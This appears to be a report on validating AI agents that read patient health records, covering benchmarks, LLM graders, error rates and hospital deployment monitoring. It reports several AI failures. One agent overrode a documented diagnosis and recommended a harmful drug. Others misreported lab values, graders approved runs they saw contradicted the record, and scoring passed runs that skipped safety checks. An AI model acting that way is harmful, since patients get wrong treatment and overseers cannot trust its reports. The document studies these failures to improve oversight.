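The last column below is an estimate that multiplies each tool's wrong changes per document by the share that affected clinical meaning.

| Documents | Tool | Wrong changes that affected clinical meaning | Clinical words lost or altered per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | Deidentify | 444 of 500 | About 14 |
| Discharge summaries | Llama 3.3 | 252 of 500 | About 13 |
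| Discharge summaries | ClinicalBERT | 263 of 500 | About 4 |
| Referral letters | Deidentify, adapted | 22 of 500 | About 4 |
| Referral letters | ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 14 of 500 | About 4 |
| Referral letters | Llama 3.3 | 89 of 500 | About 2 |

On the letters, Llama 3.3 had the highest share of harmful changes but did the least damage overall, because it made far fewer wrong changes than the other tools. Across the six rows, physicians judged that 68% to 87% of the clinical changes could affect diagnosis or treatment.

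De-identification may remove more clinical information from a longitudinal record than Aghakasiri and colleagues found, because they treated test dates as clinically irrelevant. An agent cannot tell from an undated creatinine result whether a patient's kidneys recovered. A hospital can measure the effect on its own agent by asking it the same questions about the original and de-identified notes of a sample of patients. It can run this test inside its secure system and have a clinician review every answer that changed.

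### Patients whose illness goes unrecorded

Some groups of patients are more likely than others to have a diagnosis missing from their records. In the German kidney data, 53.3% of the men with signs of chronic kidney disease had a code for it, compared with 42.7% of the women. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women had the disease, an agent that counted codes would find 533 men and 427 women and could report that the disease was 25% more common in men. According to the English audit, uncoded kidney disease is more common in deprived areas.

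Some conditions are rarely recorded. Kang and colleagues found codes for premenstrual syndrome in only 0.68% of women, although pooled estimates from other studies put its prevalence near 50%. According to *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model*, social circumstances also influence how patients divide their care among unconnected providers, which affects how complete their history looks in any one system.

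Most of this evidence concerns codes and records, not language models, but an agent that relies on those records will reproduce their gaps. There is also some evidence from prediction models. Lübberstedt and colleagues' laboratory model had an AUC of 72 for women and 68 for men, but the women included all the ovarian cancer patients, so the cancer may explain the difference. A validation should report sensitivity and predictive value separately for each large group of patients. It needs enough confirmed cases in each group, because ten affected women are too few to tell whether the agent finds 60% or 90% of cases.

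### Wording the conclusion

An agent can avoid many false statements if it must describe each condition in one of four ways. "Present" means an entry meets the stated definition of the condition. "Absent" requires an entry that rules the condition out, such as an ultrasound report showing no blockage of the kidneys. "Not recorded" means the agent searched named parts of the record and found no evidence for or against the condition. "Uncertain" means the entries conflict or have more than one reasonable explanation.

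Each statement should include the source entry and its date. For patient 9000001, whose dates are shifted, the agent could write:

| Condition | Description | Wording with source |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 3 chronic kidney disease | Present | Coded for the stay that began on 3 March 2151; creatinine was also high in November 2151 |
| Start of dialysis | Present | Discharge summary for the stay that began on 14 June 2152 |
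| Dialysis after discharge | Not recorded | No notes or results in this database after the third stay |
| End-stage kidney disease | Uncertain | Dialysis began during sepsis and acute kidney failure in June 2152; no later kidney tests, clinic notes or diagnosis code |

"Present" in the first row still depends on how reliable the code is. If the hospital has validated its kidney codes, the agent should give their predictive value next to the statement.

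The date of an entry often differs from the date the illness began. Klusty and colleagues asked their model for the earliest date of type 2 diabetes, and none of the 14 dates it gave matched the year in the reviewers' labels. Some notes described past events in phrases such as "about a decade ago", so even the reviewers had to estimate. The agent should write "first recorded in March 2151" unless a clinician documented when the disease started.

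## Comparing the agent's account of a patient with that of specialists

A hospital can validate an agent on one condition at a time, but doctors usually need several facts at once. A cancer specialist choosing a treatment needs to know which drugs the patient has already had, how well each one worked, why it was stopped, and whether her kidneys could tolerate another. Researchers test whether an agent can put together such an account by asking specialists to read the same records independently and then comparing the answers.

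### The Munich myeloma study

Multiple myeloma is a bone marrow cancer that doctors often treat for many years, changing drugs when the disease returns. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (April 2026) tested an agent on the records of 811 myeloma patients treated at a Munich university hospital between 2001 and 2026. The records contained more than 1.3 million laboratory values and 44,962 documents, with a median of 55 documents per patient.

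The researchers selected 100 patients for the main test and asked five questions from a bank of 48 about each. The simplest questions, such as whether the patient had ever had dialysis, needed only one document. Harder ones asked for the dates and doses of every cycle of a drug. The hardest required the reader to apply medical criteria to evidence from several documents and dates, such as deciding whether a patient was eligible for CAR-T therapy, which uses modified immune cells.

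Two oncologists from a group of four answered each question from the chart, without seeing each other's answers or the agent's. The two agreed on 326 of the 500 questions, and a senior haematologist settled another 143. The researchers dropped the remaining 31, nearly always because both oncologists had declined to answer from the evidence in the record. That left 469 questions with a reference answer.

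The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that the researchers ran on local hardware. It first chose from a library of 41 "skills", which are written instructions for particular kinds of problem. Under one rule, for example, a record that a patient received a drug takes priority over a plan to give it. The agent then planned its searches, used its tools for up to eight rounds and cited documents in its answer.

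For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same records in three simpler ways. The table shows how often each method agreed with the reference answers. The figures are averages over ten runs and include partial credit for incomplete lists.

| Method | One document | Several dates or documents | Applying criteria | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search once | 79.0% | 74.4% | 48.9% | 71.5% |
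| Search repeatedly | 82.4% | 77.6% | 55.4% | 75.4% |
| Read as much of the record as fits | 85.0% | 75.7% | 55.7% | 75.8% |
| Agent | 86.1% | 79.5% | 65.1% | 79.6% |

The agent's overall lead of 3.8 percentage points over the next-best method is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead was about 1 point on the simplest questions, which chance could easily explain, but 9.4 points on the hardest. The agent also did better on the longest records, though that group had only ten patients.

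Most of this advantage came from the written skills. Without them, the agent's score on the hardest questions fell from 65.1% to 53.3%, slightly below the score for reading the record directly. Removing any one of the other components, such as the advance plan or the structured memory, lowered the overall score by at most 0.4 points. The simpler methods were tested without the skills, so the comparison does not show how well they would have done with them.

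The choice of model also mattered. The agent had no advantage with Google's Gemma 4 31B, scoring 81.6% against 82.4% for repeated searching, though both scores were higher than the main agent's 79.6%. A hospital should therefore compare an agent with repeated searching on the model it intends to use, especially as the agent took about 21 seconds per question, compared with about 7 for repeated searching. *MedHarnessBench* (2026), a set of 342 healthcare tasks, makes a related comparison by running each agent with and without extra healthcare-specific support while keeping the model, tools and budget the same.

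The agent also did well on MIMIC-IV, agreeing with the reference on 84.9% of 89 questions about 20 patients. The simpler methods scored between 74.1% and 79.2%. The correct answer to 72.5% of the simplest MIMIC questions was "no", so the higher scores do not show that the agent understands English records better than German ones.

The scoring is also a weak test of how the agent handles incomplete records. The researchers dropped questions that both oncologists had declined to answer, which removed many of the cases in which the agent should have declined too. They also counted "never given" and "not documented" as the same answer when a record contained no evidence of a treatment. An agent could score well on those questions without distinguishing a treatment the patient never had from one she received at another hospital.

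### Why average agreement hides serious errors

Moll and colleagues examined the least accurate of the ten runs, in which the agent's answers differed from the reference on 115 questions. The senior haematologist reviewed every difference. In 39 cases both answers were defensible, and in 11 the agent was right and the reference was wrong. Another 6 answers were partly correct and 2 were technical failures. The remaining 57 were errors, or 12.2% of all the questions.

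The two oncologists had disagreed with each other at a similar rate, on 64 questions (13.6%), excluding ambiguous questions and differences in wording or detail. The haematologist classed an agent's error as clinically significant if a doctor who relied on it would be expected to manage the patient differently, and applied a similar standard to the oncologists' disagreements.

| | Agent's errors | Disagreements between oncologists |
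|---|---|---|
| Clinically significant | 33 (7.0% of questions) | 12 (2.6%) |
| Clinically insignificant | 24 (5.1%) | 52 (11.1%) |
| Total | 57 (12.2%) | 64 (13.6%) |

The totals are close, but 58% of the agent's errors were clinically significant, compared with 19% of the oncologists' disagreements. An average agreement score cannot show this difference because it gives every question the same weight, so getting the date of an old scan slightly wrong lowers the score as much as failing to report that a patient has already had a drug that did not work.

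A hospital that relies on agreement scores can also misjudge which questions are dangerous. The agent's agreement fell from 86% on the simplest questions to 65% on the hardest, but its serious errors were about equally common at every level (14 of 200 questions, 12 of 179 and 7 of 90, from simplest to hardest). Both answers were defensible in half of the differences on the hardest questions. If a hospital let the agent answer only simple questions, the agent's agreement score would rise, but about 1 answer in 14 would still contain a serious error.

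The comparison with oncologists probably makes the agent look better than it should, because either oncologist's mistake can cause a disagreement. If one oncologist was wrong in each of the 12 serious disagreements, each oncologist made a serious error in about 1.3% of answers on average, compared with 7.0% for the agent. This estimate leaves out any mistakes that both oncologists made. But the agent's 7.0% comes from its worst run, so its usual rate may be somewhat lower.

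Checking the agent's citations would not catch all of these errors. Reviewers examined the citations in 96 answers, half of which matched the reference. The cited documents fully supported all 48 matching answers, but they also fully supported 26 of the 48 that didn't match. Some of those 26 were defensible alternatives, but a doctor who checks only the cited documents may miss a later or more relevant one that contradicts them.

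### PhysicianBench

The myeloma questions have short answers, but a specialist advising on a patient also has to recommend treatment, order tests and write a note. *PhysicianBench*, which Stanford researchers released in May 2026, tests all of this. Its 100 tasks come from real cases in which primary care doctors asked specialists for written advice. The agent reads the chart through FHIR, places orders in a test system and writes up its plan. The clinical answers come from the specialists' original replies, and 11 physicians reviewed the tasks.

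Each task has several checkpoints, and the agent must pass all of them to complete the task. The table shows results for six of the 12 models tested, with pass^3 in the last column.

| Model | Released | Tasks completed, average | Completed in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 46.3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 31.7% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 29.3% | 18% |
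| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 27.7% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 23.0% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.0% | 3% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each correctly answered about 85% of the questions about single patients in *EHR-Complex*, so skill at finding facts in a database does not guarantee success on these tasks. Part of the gap comes from the strict scoring, because an agent must pass every checkpoint to complete a task. There are 670 checkpoints, or almost seven per task. An agent with an independent 89% chance of passing each checkpoint would complete only about 46% of the tasks.

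Across the 12 models, about half of the failed checkpoints involved clinical reasoning and only 12% involved finding data. In a comparison of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both models seldom reached an outright wrong conclusion. More often, they had the right general idea but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. They also sometimes wrote the correct action in the note but never placed the order. Many failed tasks may therefore be less dangerous than the serious errors in the myeloma study, and the 46% and 79.6% scores are not comparable.

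### A wrong diagnosis from accurate data

In one of the rarer wrong conclusions, the agent found the right diagnosis in a patient's chart and then replaced it. The patient was a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, meaning her adrenal glands did not make enough hormones. In the primary form, also called Addison's disease, the glands themselves are damaged and usually make too little of both cortisol and aldosterone, a hormone that controls salt and water. In the secondary form, the glands lack the signal to make cortisol but still produce aldosterone.

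The woman was taking 15 milligrams of hydrocortisone a day to replace cortisol. She reported fatigue, a poor appetite, a fast heartbeat and unstable blood pressure. The task was to establish which form she had, decide whether her dose was adequate and write a plan.

Claude Opus 4.6 first retrieved the patient's diagnoses, drugs, laboratory results and vital signs. Her diagnosis code was for unspecified adrenal insufficiency, so the agent searched for several more specific codes, but found none. It then searched the notes and found a record of a phone call from earlier that month saying that she had secondary adrenal insufficiency. Her doctors had diagnosed it in 2019 and attributed it to steroid eye drops and opioids.

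The agent nevertheless concluded in its plan that she had the primary form. It cited her high renin level, which tends to rise when aldosterone is lacking, along with a sodium level near the bottom of the normal range and a potassium level near the top. It also cited her underactive thyroid, which can accompany autoimmune adrenal disease. These findings were all in the chart, but the agent had also retrieved an aldosterone result of 37 nanograms per decilitre, which did not suggest a shortage of the hormone.

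The mistake led the agent to recommend fludrocortisone, a drug that replaces aldosterone, and to call its absence from her prescriptions a critical gap. Patients with the secondary form do not need the drug, and it can raise blood pressure, lower potassium and cause fluid overload. This woman already had high blood pressure, with readings of up to 164.

The agent also failed to order the cardiology referral that the task required. Instead, it advised a referral only if the patient's blood pressure remained poorly controlled after four to six weeks. According to the project page for *PhysicianBench*, the agent passed two of the six checkpoints.

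A reviewer who checked only the plan's laboratory values would have found them correct. To catch the error, the reviewer would have needed to read the telephone note or ask why the plan contradicted an established diagnosis. A useful rule for a hospital's agent would be to report any conflict between its conclusion and a documented diagnosis, and leave the decision to a doctor.

The chart was based on a real patient's but altered to protect privacy. The researchers had changed laboratory values, removed some diagnoses, added others and had a language model rewrite the notes. Physicians checked that each task still made medical sense, but the changes could make some charts less coherent than the originals.

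### Results for newer models

The newest model on the *PhysicianBench* leaderboard is GPT-5.5, and stronger models have appeared since. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested some of them on 75 tasks, including querying large clinical databases and interpreting medical images. In results dated 27 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 57.3% of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each completed 50.7%.

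These results do not show how much the newer models would improve on GPT-5.5's 46% in *PhysicianBench*, because the tasks are different. The overall scores also do not measure only the ability to read a patient's record, because they depend partly on reading CT and MRI scans, which were especially difficult. First and second place are only five tasks apart out of 75, and the 95% confidence interval for the best score runs from about 46% to 68%, so the ranking could easily change on another set of tasks. Each agent attempted each task only once, so its consistency is unknown.

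### Long histories and repeated errors

An agent may fail because it lacks medical knowledge or because it does not find or use the right facts. Xiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *ObGynLongBench* with 1,500 multiple-choice questions about 976 pregnancies at one Chinese hospital. They derived the correct answers from textbooks and clinical guidelines. Each model answered every question three times: with only the relevant facts, with all the records from that day, and with the whole history up to that point.

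| Model | Relevant facts only | Same-day records | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1% | 67.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.4% | 62.3% | 64.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.8% | 61.2% | 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.5% | 58.5% | 59.8% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 64.0% | 48.1% | 41.3% |

All 17 models did worse with a patient's whole history than with the relevant facts alone, even though the history contained those facts. Accuracy also fell as histories grew longer. Most models still did better with the whole history than with one day's records, because earlier visits held evidence they needed, but MedGemma, a small medical model, did worse. The commercial models were all small, fast versions, so the test did not measure what the strongest models could do.

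Agents that searched the history recovered about 30% of the accuracy that models lost when they read all of it. Averaged over three Qwen3.5 models, accuracy was 75.1% with the relevant facts, 59.6% when the models read the whole history and 64.2% when they worked as agents. When the models instead read one week of records at a time and updated a running summary, they scored 57.9%, worse than when they read everything at once. They did particularly badly on questions that depended on evidence from several visits. A hospital that saves an agent's summary and discards the detail behind it may have the same problem.

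Xiang and colleagues also looked at 240 patients for whom there were two questions, each from a different point in the same pregnancy. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 61.4% of the second questions correctly when it had got the first one right, but 48.8% when it had got the first one wrong. One possible explanation is that some records are confusing throughout. If errors cluster by patient, a doctor who consults an agent repeatedly about such a patient could get several wrong answers, even if the agent scores well on average.

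The evidence for this clustering is still weak. Haiku had the largest difference among the six models compared, at 12.6 points, but its smaller group had only about 80 patients, so chance could just about explain even that gap. For Gemini 3 Flash, the two figures were almost equal, at 67.3% and 66.7%. Evaluators should still allow for clustering when they calculate a margin of error, because five answers about one patient may provide less information than five answers about different patients. Moll and colleagues did so in the myeloma study by resampling whole patients instead of single questions.

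### Automated graders

Specialist review is slow and expensive. In *PhysicianBench*, physicians spent about 20 minutes on each review of a task, and the tasks needed at least two rounds on average. Reviewing all 100 tasks would have taken at least 67 hours, before anyone assessed an agent's work. Many researchers now use a second language model as the grader. *PhysicianBench* uses one to grade clinical reasoning and written notes, and ordinary software to check whether the agent placed the right orders.

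A grader needs its own validation. In *CliniCIRCA*, Zhang and colleagues compared a grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with clinicians on timelines that Gemini 2.5 Pro had built from 52 discharge summaries. The timelines contained 15,891 events, each with a date or a label such as "before admission". Clinician-guided review found 629 errors, about 4% of the events. The grader agreed with the clinicians on the great majority of events, but a grader that approved every event would have agreed with them on about 96%.

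A better measure is how much the grader and the clinicians agreed about which events were wrong. Zhang and colleagues report a positive agreement of 0.669, which is twice the number of events that both flagged as wrong, divided by the total number of flags from both. If the grader and the clinicians had flagged the same number of events, about two-thirds of the events flagged by each would also have been flagged by the other.

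The grader had particular trouble with medications from before the admission and with how precise a date should be. Both matter in a longitudinal record. If a timeline shows a patient starting a drug on the day of admission when she has taken it for years, a doctor might wrongly blame the drug for her symptoms.

When Zhang and colleagues used the grader on written summaries of the timelines, it had the opposite problem and flagged far too many errors. Human reviewers upheld only 39 of the 262 errors it flagged in 52 summaries. It was better at identifying which summaries had any errors, and its error counts ranked the summaries in roughly the same order as the reviewers' counts. The grader could therefore help a hospital decide which summaries a clinician should read first, but its error counts are not reliable enough to give an error rate.

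### Finding what a summary leaves out

Omissions are harder to grade than false statements, because the grader has no sentence to check. They may also be more common. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 invented statements in 147 AI-written chart summaries.

Lin and colleagues built a tool that learns what is important from summaries that doctors wrote before language models were common. A language model labelled 2.9 million sentences in the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions by whether the doctor's summary reflected their content, and the researchers trained a smaller model to predict those labels. For a new patient, the trained model picks the 100 sentences whose content a doctor would most likely include. A language model then checks whether the AI-written summary covers them, and the tool lists any that are missing.

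If an agent's summary of the fictional patient 9000001 left out "Started dialysis for high potassium", the tool could flag the omission even if nobody had told it to look for dialysis. But it would need access to the note containing that line, and it could not detect that her later kidney tests are missing from the record.

The researchers tested the tool on summaries of 25 admissions and compared it with a system that used a language model to judge the importance of every sentence. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked omissions from each system for every admission, without knowing which system had found them.

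| Result | OmitEHR | Language model judging every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 of 250 | 83 of 250 |
| Omissions confirmed by both clinicians | 71 of 250 | 17 of 250 |
| Average per summary, at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Average per summary, both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |

*OmitEHR* found more omissions by either standard. Each check took less than 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 US cents. But the clinicians disagreed on half of the 141 omissions that at least one of them confirmed, so what counts as important depends partly on the reader. The clinicians also saw a language model's short explanation of each sentence, which may have influenced them.

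The test does not measure how many important omissions the tool missed, because nobody searched the complete records for them. Lin and colleagues estimate that doing so would have meant reading about 580 sentences per admission. The tool can also learn to overlook information that doctors often wrongly leave out. If doctors at a hospital rarely mention a patient's depression in their summaries, the tool may not flag its absence.

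### Graders need the database responses

An agent can reach the right answer without doing the necessary checks. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, November 2026) tested whether graders notice when this happens. The study started with 193 correct runs on tasks such as looking up a laboratory result and ordering a drug, then used 416 faulty copies of these runs, each with one deliberate error. In some copies, the agent ordered potassium without first checking the patient's potassium level but gave the same final answer as in the correct run.

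Six open models graded the correct and faulty runs separately. Ghafouri measured discrimination, the share of faulty runs that a grader flags minus the share of matching correct runs that it flags. A grader that flags everything therefore scores 0, and a perfect grader scores 1. The table shows the six models' average scores when they were instructed to examine each step. Each row adds to the information in the row above.

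| Information given to the grader | Discrimination when the error left the final answer unchanged | Discrimination when the error changed the final answer | Correct runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The agent's queries and orders | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The database's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

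When the graders saw only the final answer, they could not tell faulty runs from correct ones and flagged more than half of the correct runs. Seeing the database's responses made the biggest difference to false alarms. The responses were especially important when the agent misreported a clinical value, because a grader cannot recognise a false potassium result without seeing the true one. Similarly, in the adrenal case, a grader that saw only the finished plan would not have seen the telephone note with the correct diagnosis.

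The agent's reasoning did not help the graders overall and made them worse at detecting misreported values, which remained the hardest errors to catch even with the full run. Ghafouri read 40 explanations that graders gave for approving faulty runs. In nine of them, the grader noted that the reported value contradicted the record but still called the run safe. A hospital should therefore not rely on a grader's verdict without reading some of its explanations.

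MedGemma 27B, a grader with medical training, performed worse than Gemma 3 27B, a general model of the same size, and failed to flag four of nine tenfold overdoses. Combining all six graders improved discrimination only slightly, from 0.81 for the best single model to about 0.85, because they tended to miss the same errors.

Adding a rule-based software checker was more useful. A majority of the graders caught 87% of the faults, the checker caught 71%, and the two together caught 97%. The checker caught every skipped laboratory test and 70% of the misreported values. It caught none of the wrong medical codes, but a majority of the graders caught all of them. The scoring program that came with the original tasks passed all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory test, so an agent can get a high benchmark score even when some of its work is unsafe.

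For the 97% figure, Ghafouri counted a run as correct only if it had already passed the rule-based checker. The checker therefore could not raise a false alarm on any correct run, though it might raise many in real use. The tasks were also short, each faulty run had just one artificial error, and no clinician reviewed the severity ratings.

False alarms make up a larger share of warnings when errors are rare, just as they do when a diagnosis is rare. Ghafouri calculates that only 25% of the best grader's warnings would be correct if 1% of an agent's runs were faulty, and 63% if 5% were. Specialists would have to review a random sample of approved runs as well as the warnings, as they do when validating diagnoses.

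The database's responses contain the patient's data, so the hospital's limits on where the agent runs should also cover any grader that receives them. All six of Ghafouri's graders were open models that a hospital could run itself, and the best two, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, were not the largest. The grader's explanations can also contain patient details, so the hospital should store them under the same access rules as the agent's log.

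## Deciding what evidence is enough for each use

Graders and software checkers can find many of an agent's mistakes, but a hospital still has to decide how many it can accept, which depends on how people use the agent's output. If an agent wrongly concludes that the fictional patient 9000001 has end-stage kidney disease, a researcher looking for ideas may lose an afternoon. A doctor who trusts the same conclusion could start planning a transplant. An agent with permission to change prescriptions could alter her drugs before anyone has read her chart.

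### Five uses, from least to most harmful errors

| Use | Example | Likely result of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Research hypothesis | The agent notices that patients on one drug start dialysis sooner | Researchers test a false idea and drop it |
| Cohort count | The agent counts the patients who started dialysis last year | The hospital plans for the wrong number, or a study publishes it |
| Flag for a clinician to check | The agent lists patients who may have undiagnosed kidney disease | A clinician wastes time on a healthy patient, or nobody looks at a sick one |
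| Summary relied on in care | The agent prepares a patient's history for a clinic appointment | The doctor treats the wrong disease or misses the right one |
| Action without review | The agent lowers a drug dose after a high creatinine result | The patient gets the wrong treatment before anyone notices |

The order is only a guide, because a wrong count that leads a hospital to close a dialysis unit could do more harm than a wrong date in a summary.

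Research needs the least clinical evidence but often the most evidence about re-identification, because researchers have no need to know who a patient is and may work outside the hospital. A doctor treating patient 9000001 already knows who she is, so a summary with a k of 1 does not reveal her identity to that doctor. When an agent helps with care, the main privacy concerns are whether it opened only the right charts and whether it sent their contents anywhere else.

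### How many cases to check

Suppose clinicians check an agent's summaries of 300 different patients and find no serious errors. If 1% of all its summaries contained a serious error, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the result supports a serious error rate below about 1%, at 95% confidence. When a large sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same upper limit.

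| Independent cases with no serious error | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One serious error among the 300 cases would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The hospital would then need about 475 cases in total, with no further errors, to support a rate below 1%.

When a test finds several errors, the usual approximate 95% range for the true error rate is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the observed error rate and n is the number of independent cases. In the Munich myeloma study, the agent made 33 clinically significant errors on 469 questions, or 7.0%, which gives a range of 4.7% to 9.3%.

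That range is too narrow if errors cluster by patient, because the 469 questions concerned only 100 patients. Statisticians allow for this by replacing n with a smaller number:

effective number of cases = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the average number of questions per patient, and ρ (rho) measures how strongly errors cluster by patient. It is 0 if errors do not cluster and 1 if the agent gets each patient's questions either all right or all wrong. With 4.69 questions per patient and an illustrative ρ of 0.2, the 469 questions provide as much information as about 270 independent ones, and the range widens to between 4% and 10%. If ρ were 1, the range would be 2% to 12%.

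Repeated runs can create the same problem. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes a chatbot that answers questions about surgical patients from a hospital's own protocols. It was right 232 times out of 240, but the 240 came from running the same 80 cases three times. On the first run it got 78 of the 80 right, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 91% to 99%. Rerunning the same cases shows whether the answers are consistent, but shows little about how the chatbot would handle other patients.

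The test cases also have to resemble the agent's real work. Finding no errors in 300 short charts does not establish an error rate for patients with 20 years of records.

A low error rate can still mean many errors in a large hospital system. Staff at Duke University's hospitals gave an agent called Scout 80,465 tasks in 11 months (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*). If 1% of those tasks had led to a serious error, there would have been about 800 of them.

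### Local tests, silent running and trials

Results from another hospital are a reason to test an agent, but they cannot replace a local test, because hospitals differ in how they lay out tables and write notes, and in the patients they treat. Performance also varies by task. In two early pilots at Stanford, two-thirds of the summaries written for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, but only one-eighth of the shift summaries written for nurses were (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026, *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*).

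Staff at Duke can save an instruction for Scout and reuse it with other patients, and Duke requires more evidence as more people use the instruction. If only the author uses it, the author must check every answer. Before it is shared with up to about five people, the local team must test it on at least five patients and find more than 85% of the answers accurate, complete and relevant. Before it is shared with up to about 20, the team must evaluate at least 30 runs, including for safety. Instructions for everyone need central approval and continuing automated checks. By August 2026, staff had used 752 saved instructions, and two had received central approval.

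Matching the evidence to the number of users makes sense, but the samples are small. An instruction that causes a serious error for one patient in ten would have a 59% chance of producing no such errors in a test on five patients, and a 4% chance in a test on 30. These tests can therefore catch an instruction that fails often, but they cannot show that serious errors are rare. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

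After a local test, a hospital can run the agent silently, which means it works on current patients but its answers do not reach the people treating them. Reviewers later compare the answers with the charts. This can expose problems that old test data hide, such as a laboratory feed that arrives hours late. The PEACH researchers used a silent period before release and amended one of the protocols as a result. A silent run cannot show how doctors will use the answers, because they do not see them.

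A prospective trial can measure how a tool affects clinicians' work. From September to December 2025, Duke ran a randomised crossover trial of Scout in seven specialties, in which clinicians worked both with and without it. Graders did not know whether Scout had been used. Scout reduced the time per task by 37.6% (95% confidence interval about 31% to 44%). Work done with Scout was more complete, and its accuracy and relevance were non-inferior, meaning that they were not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

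Researchers also reviewed 187 of Scout's claims and found none that it had invented. If the claims were independent, up to 1.6% of all its claims could be invented. At that rate, about a quarter of summaries with 20 claims would contain at least one invented claim. The trial is still the best evidence that a tool like this can save doctors time without making their work less accurate. It did not measure whether patients did better, and Yeh and colleagues say Scout's effect on safety remains unknown.

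### After the model or its settings change

A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and data that was tested. At Stanford, each automated task has a set of test patients for whom clinicians have agreed on the correct answers, and staff rerun the task on these patients whenever the language model changes. They also extract some of these patients' records again to check whether the hospital's data have changed.

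An ordinary change of settings can matter as much as a new model. To reduce costs, Duke replaced Scout's one-click search of a patient's whole history with a default two-year window. The median cost was $1.51 for a search of the full history and $0.13 for one of the last 30 days. Doctors can still enter earlier dates by hand, but one who accepts the default could miss a cancer treated five years ago. The trial took place before this change, so its findings on completeness may not apply to the new default.

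Small retests after an update often miss a decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious errors from 2% to 4%, a hospital would need to compare about 1,140 cases from before the update with another 1,140 from after it. Giving the old and new versions the same cases is more efficient. Clinicians can then review the answers that differ, plus a random sample of those that match.

Known faults need their own tests. In May 2026, Duke's developers found that Scout could write an answer with no evidence if part of it failed during a search. They moved the evidence check to just before the final answer and added two tests that must pass before every release.

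### What Stanford found after launch

Stanford's ChatEHR has some of the most detailed published monitoring data. It is built into the hospital's record system and gives a language model either a patient's whole record or the parts the user selects. It splits very long records into sections the model reads in parallel. Stanford opened it to about 7,000 doctors and other senior clinicians in September 2025, after a pilot with 150 users. In the first three months, 1,075 people completed the training and used it in 23,000 sessions. By July 2026 it had more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*.

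Shah and colleagues could not write a test for every question in advance, so they studied what users asked. Summaries were the most common request. The researchers checked the 719 summaries in a 10% sample of conversations from the first three months. For each passage of a summary, software found up to 200 similar passages in the patient's record, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether they supported it.

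On average, a summary had 0.73 claims with no basis in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it. Half of the summaries had at most one claim of either kind. The average total of 2.33 was only slightly lower than the 2.49 found in a month of the pilot. People who examined the pilot errors found that most involved the order of events, numbers such as test results, who had done something, or the reason for a patient's care.

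These figures should worry a doctor who plans to rely on a summary without checking it, but they do not show how often serious errors occur. The software also rated how much harm each summary could cause, but the published results include neither those ratings nor a false-alarm rate for the checker. The automated grader in the *CliniCIRCA* study flagged far too many errors in summaries, so the true number at Stanford could be much lower. But the checker looked only at what the summaries contained, so it could not find omissions. The figures date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

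User ratings were much less informative. About 5% of ChatEHR's users gave any, and two-thirds of the ratings were positive. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied a record assistant at an academic medical centre, where users rated only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%). Trainee doctors used it often but seldom rated it, while nurses rated it much more often. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel report that feedback fell once use became routine at the European university hospital that built its own assistant. A doctor can also give a fluent summary a good rating without noticing an error in it.

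Unell and colleagues trained a model to predict which answers users would reject, based on the question, the user's job and department, and which language model would answer. Its AUC was 72, where 50 is chance. A hospital could use such predictions to choose answers for extra checks, but it would still need to check a random sample as well, because users reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones.

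### Can clinicians catch the errors?

Many hospitals rely on the clinician to check the agent's work, with good reason. The clinician knows the patient, can open the chart and is already responsible for the decision. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge summary at Duke noticed that the model sometimes misread written descriptions of doses and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only people who knew how doctors write prescriptions could spot the mistake. Duke instructed the model to copy medication details word for word and never calculate doses, and later applied this rule to every Scout user.

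Human reviewers can also overrule software often. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes records from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the approval rate to 84%. The reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not.

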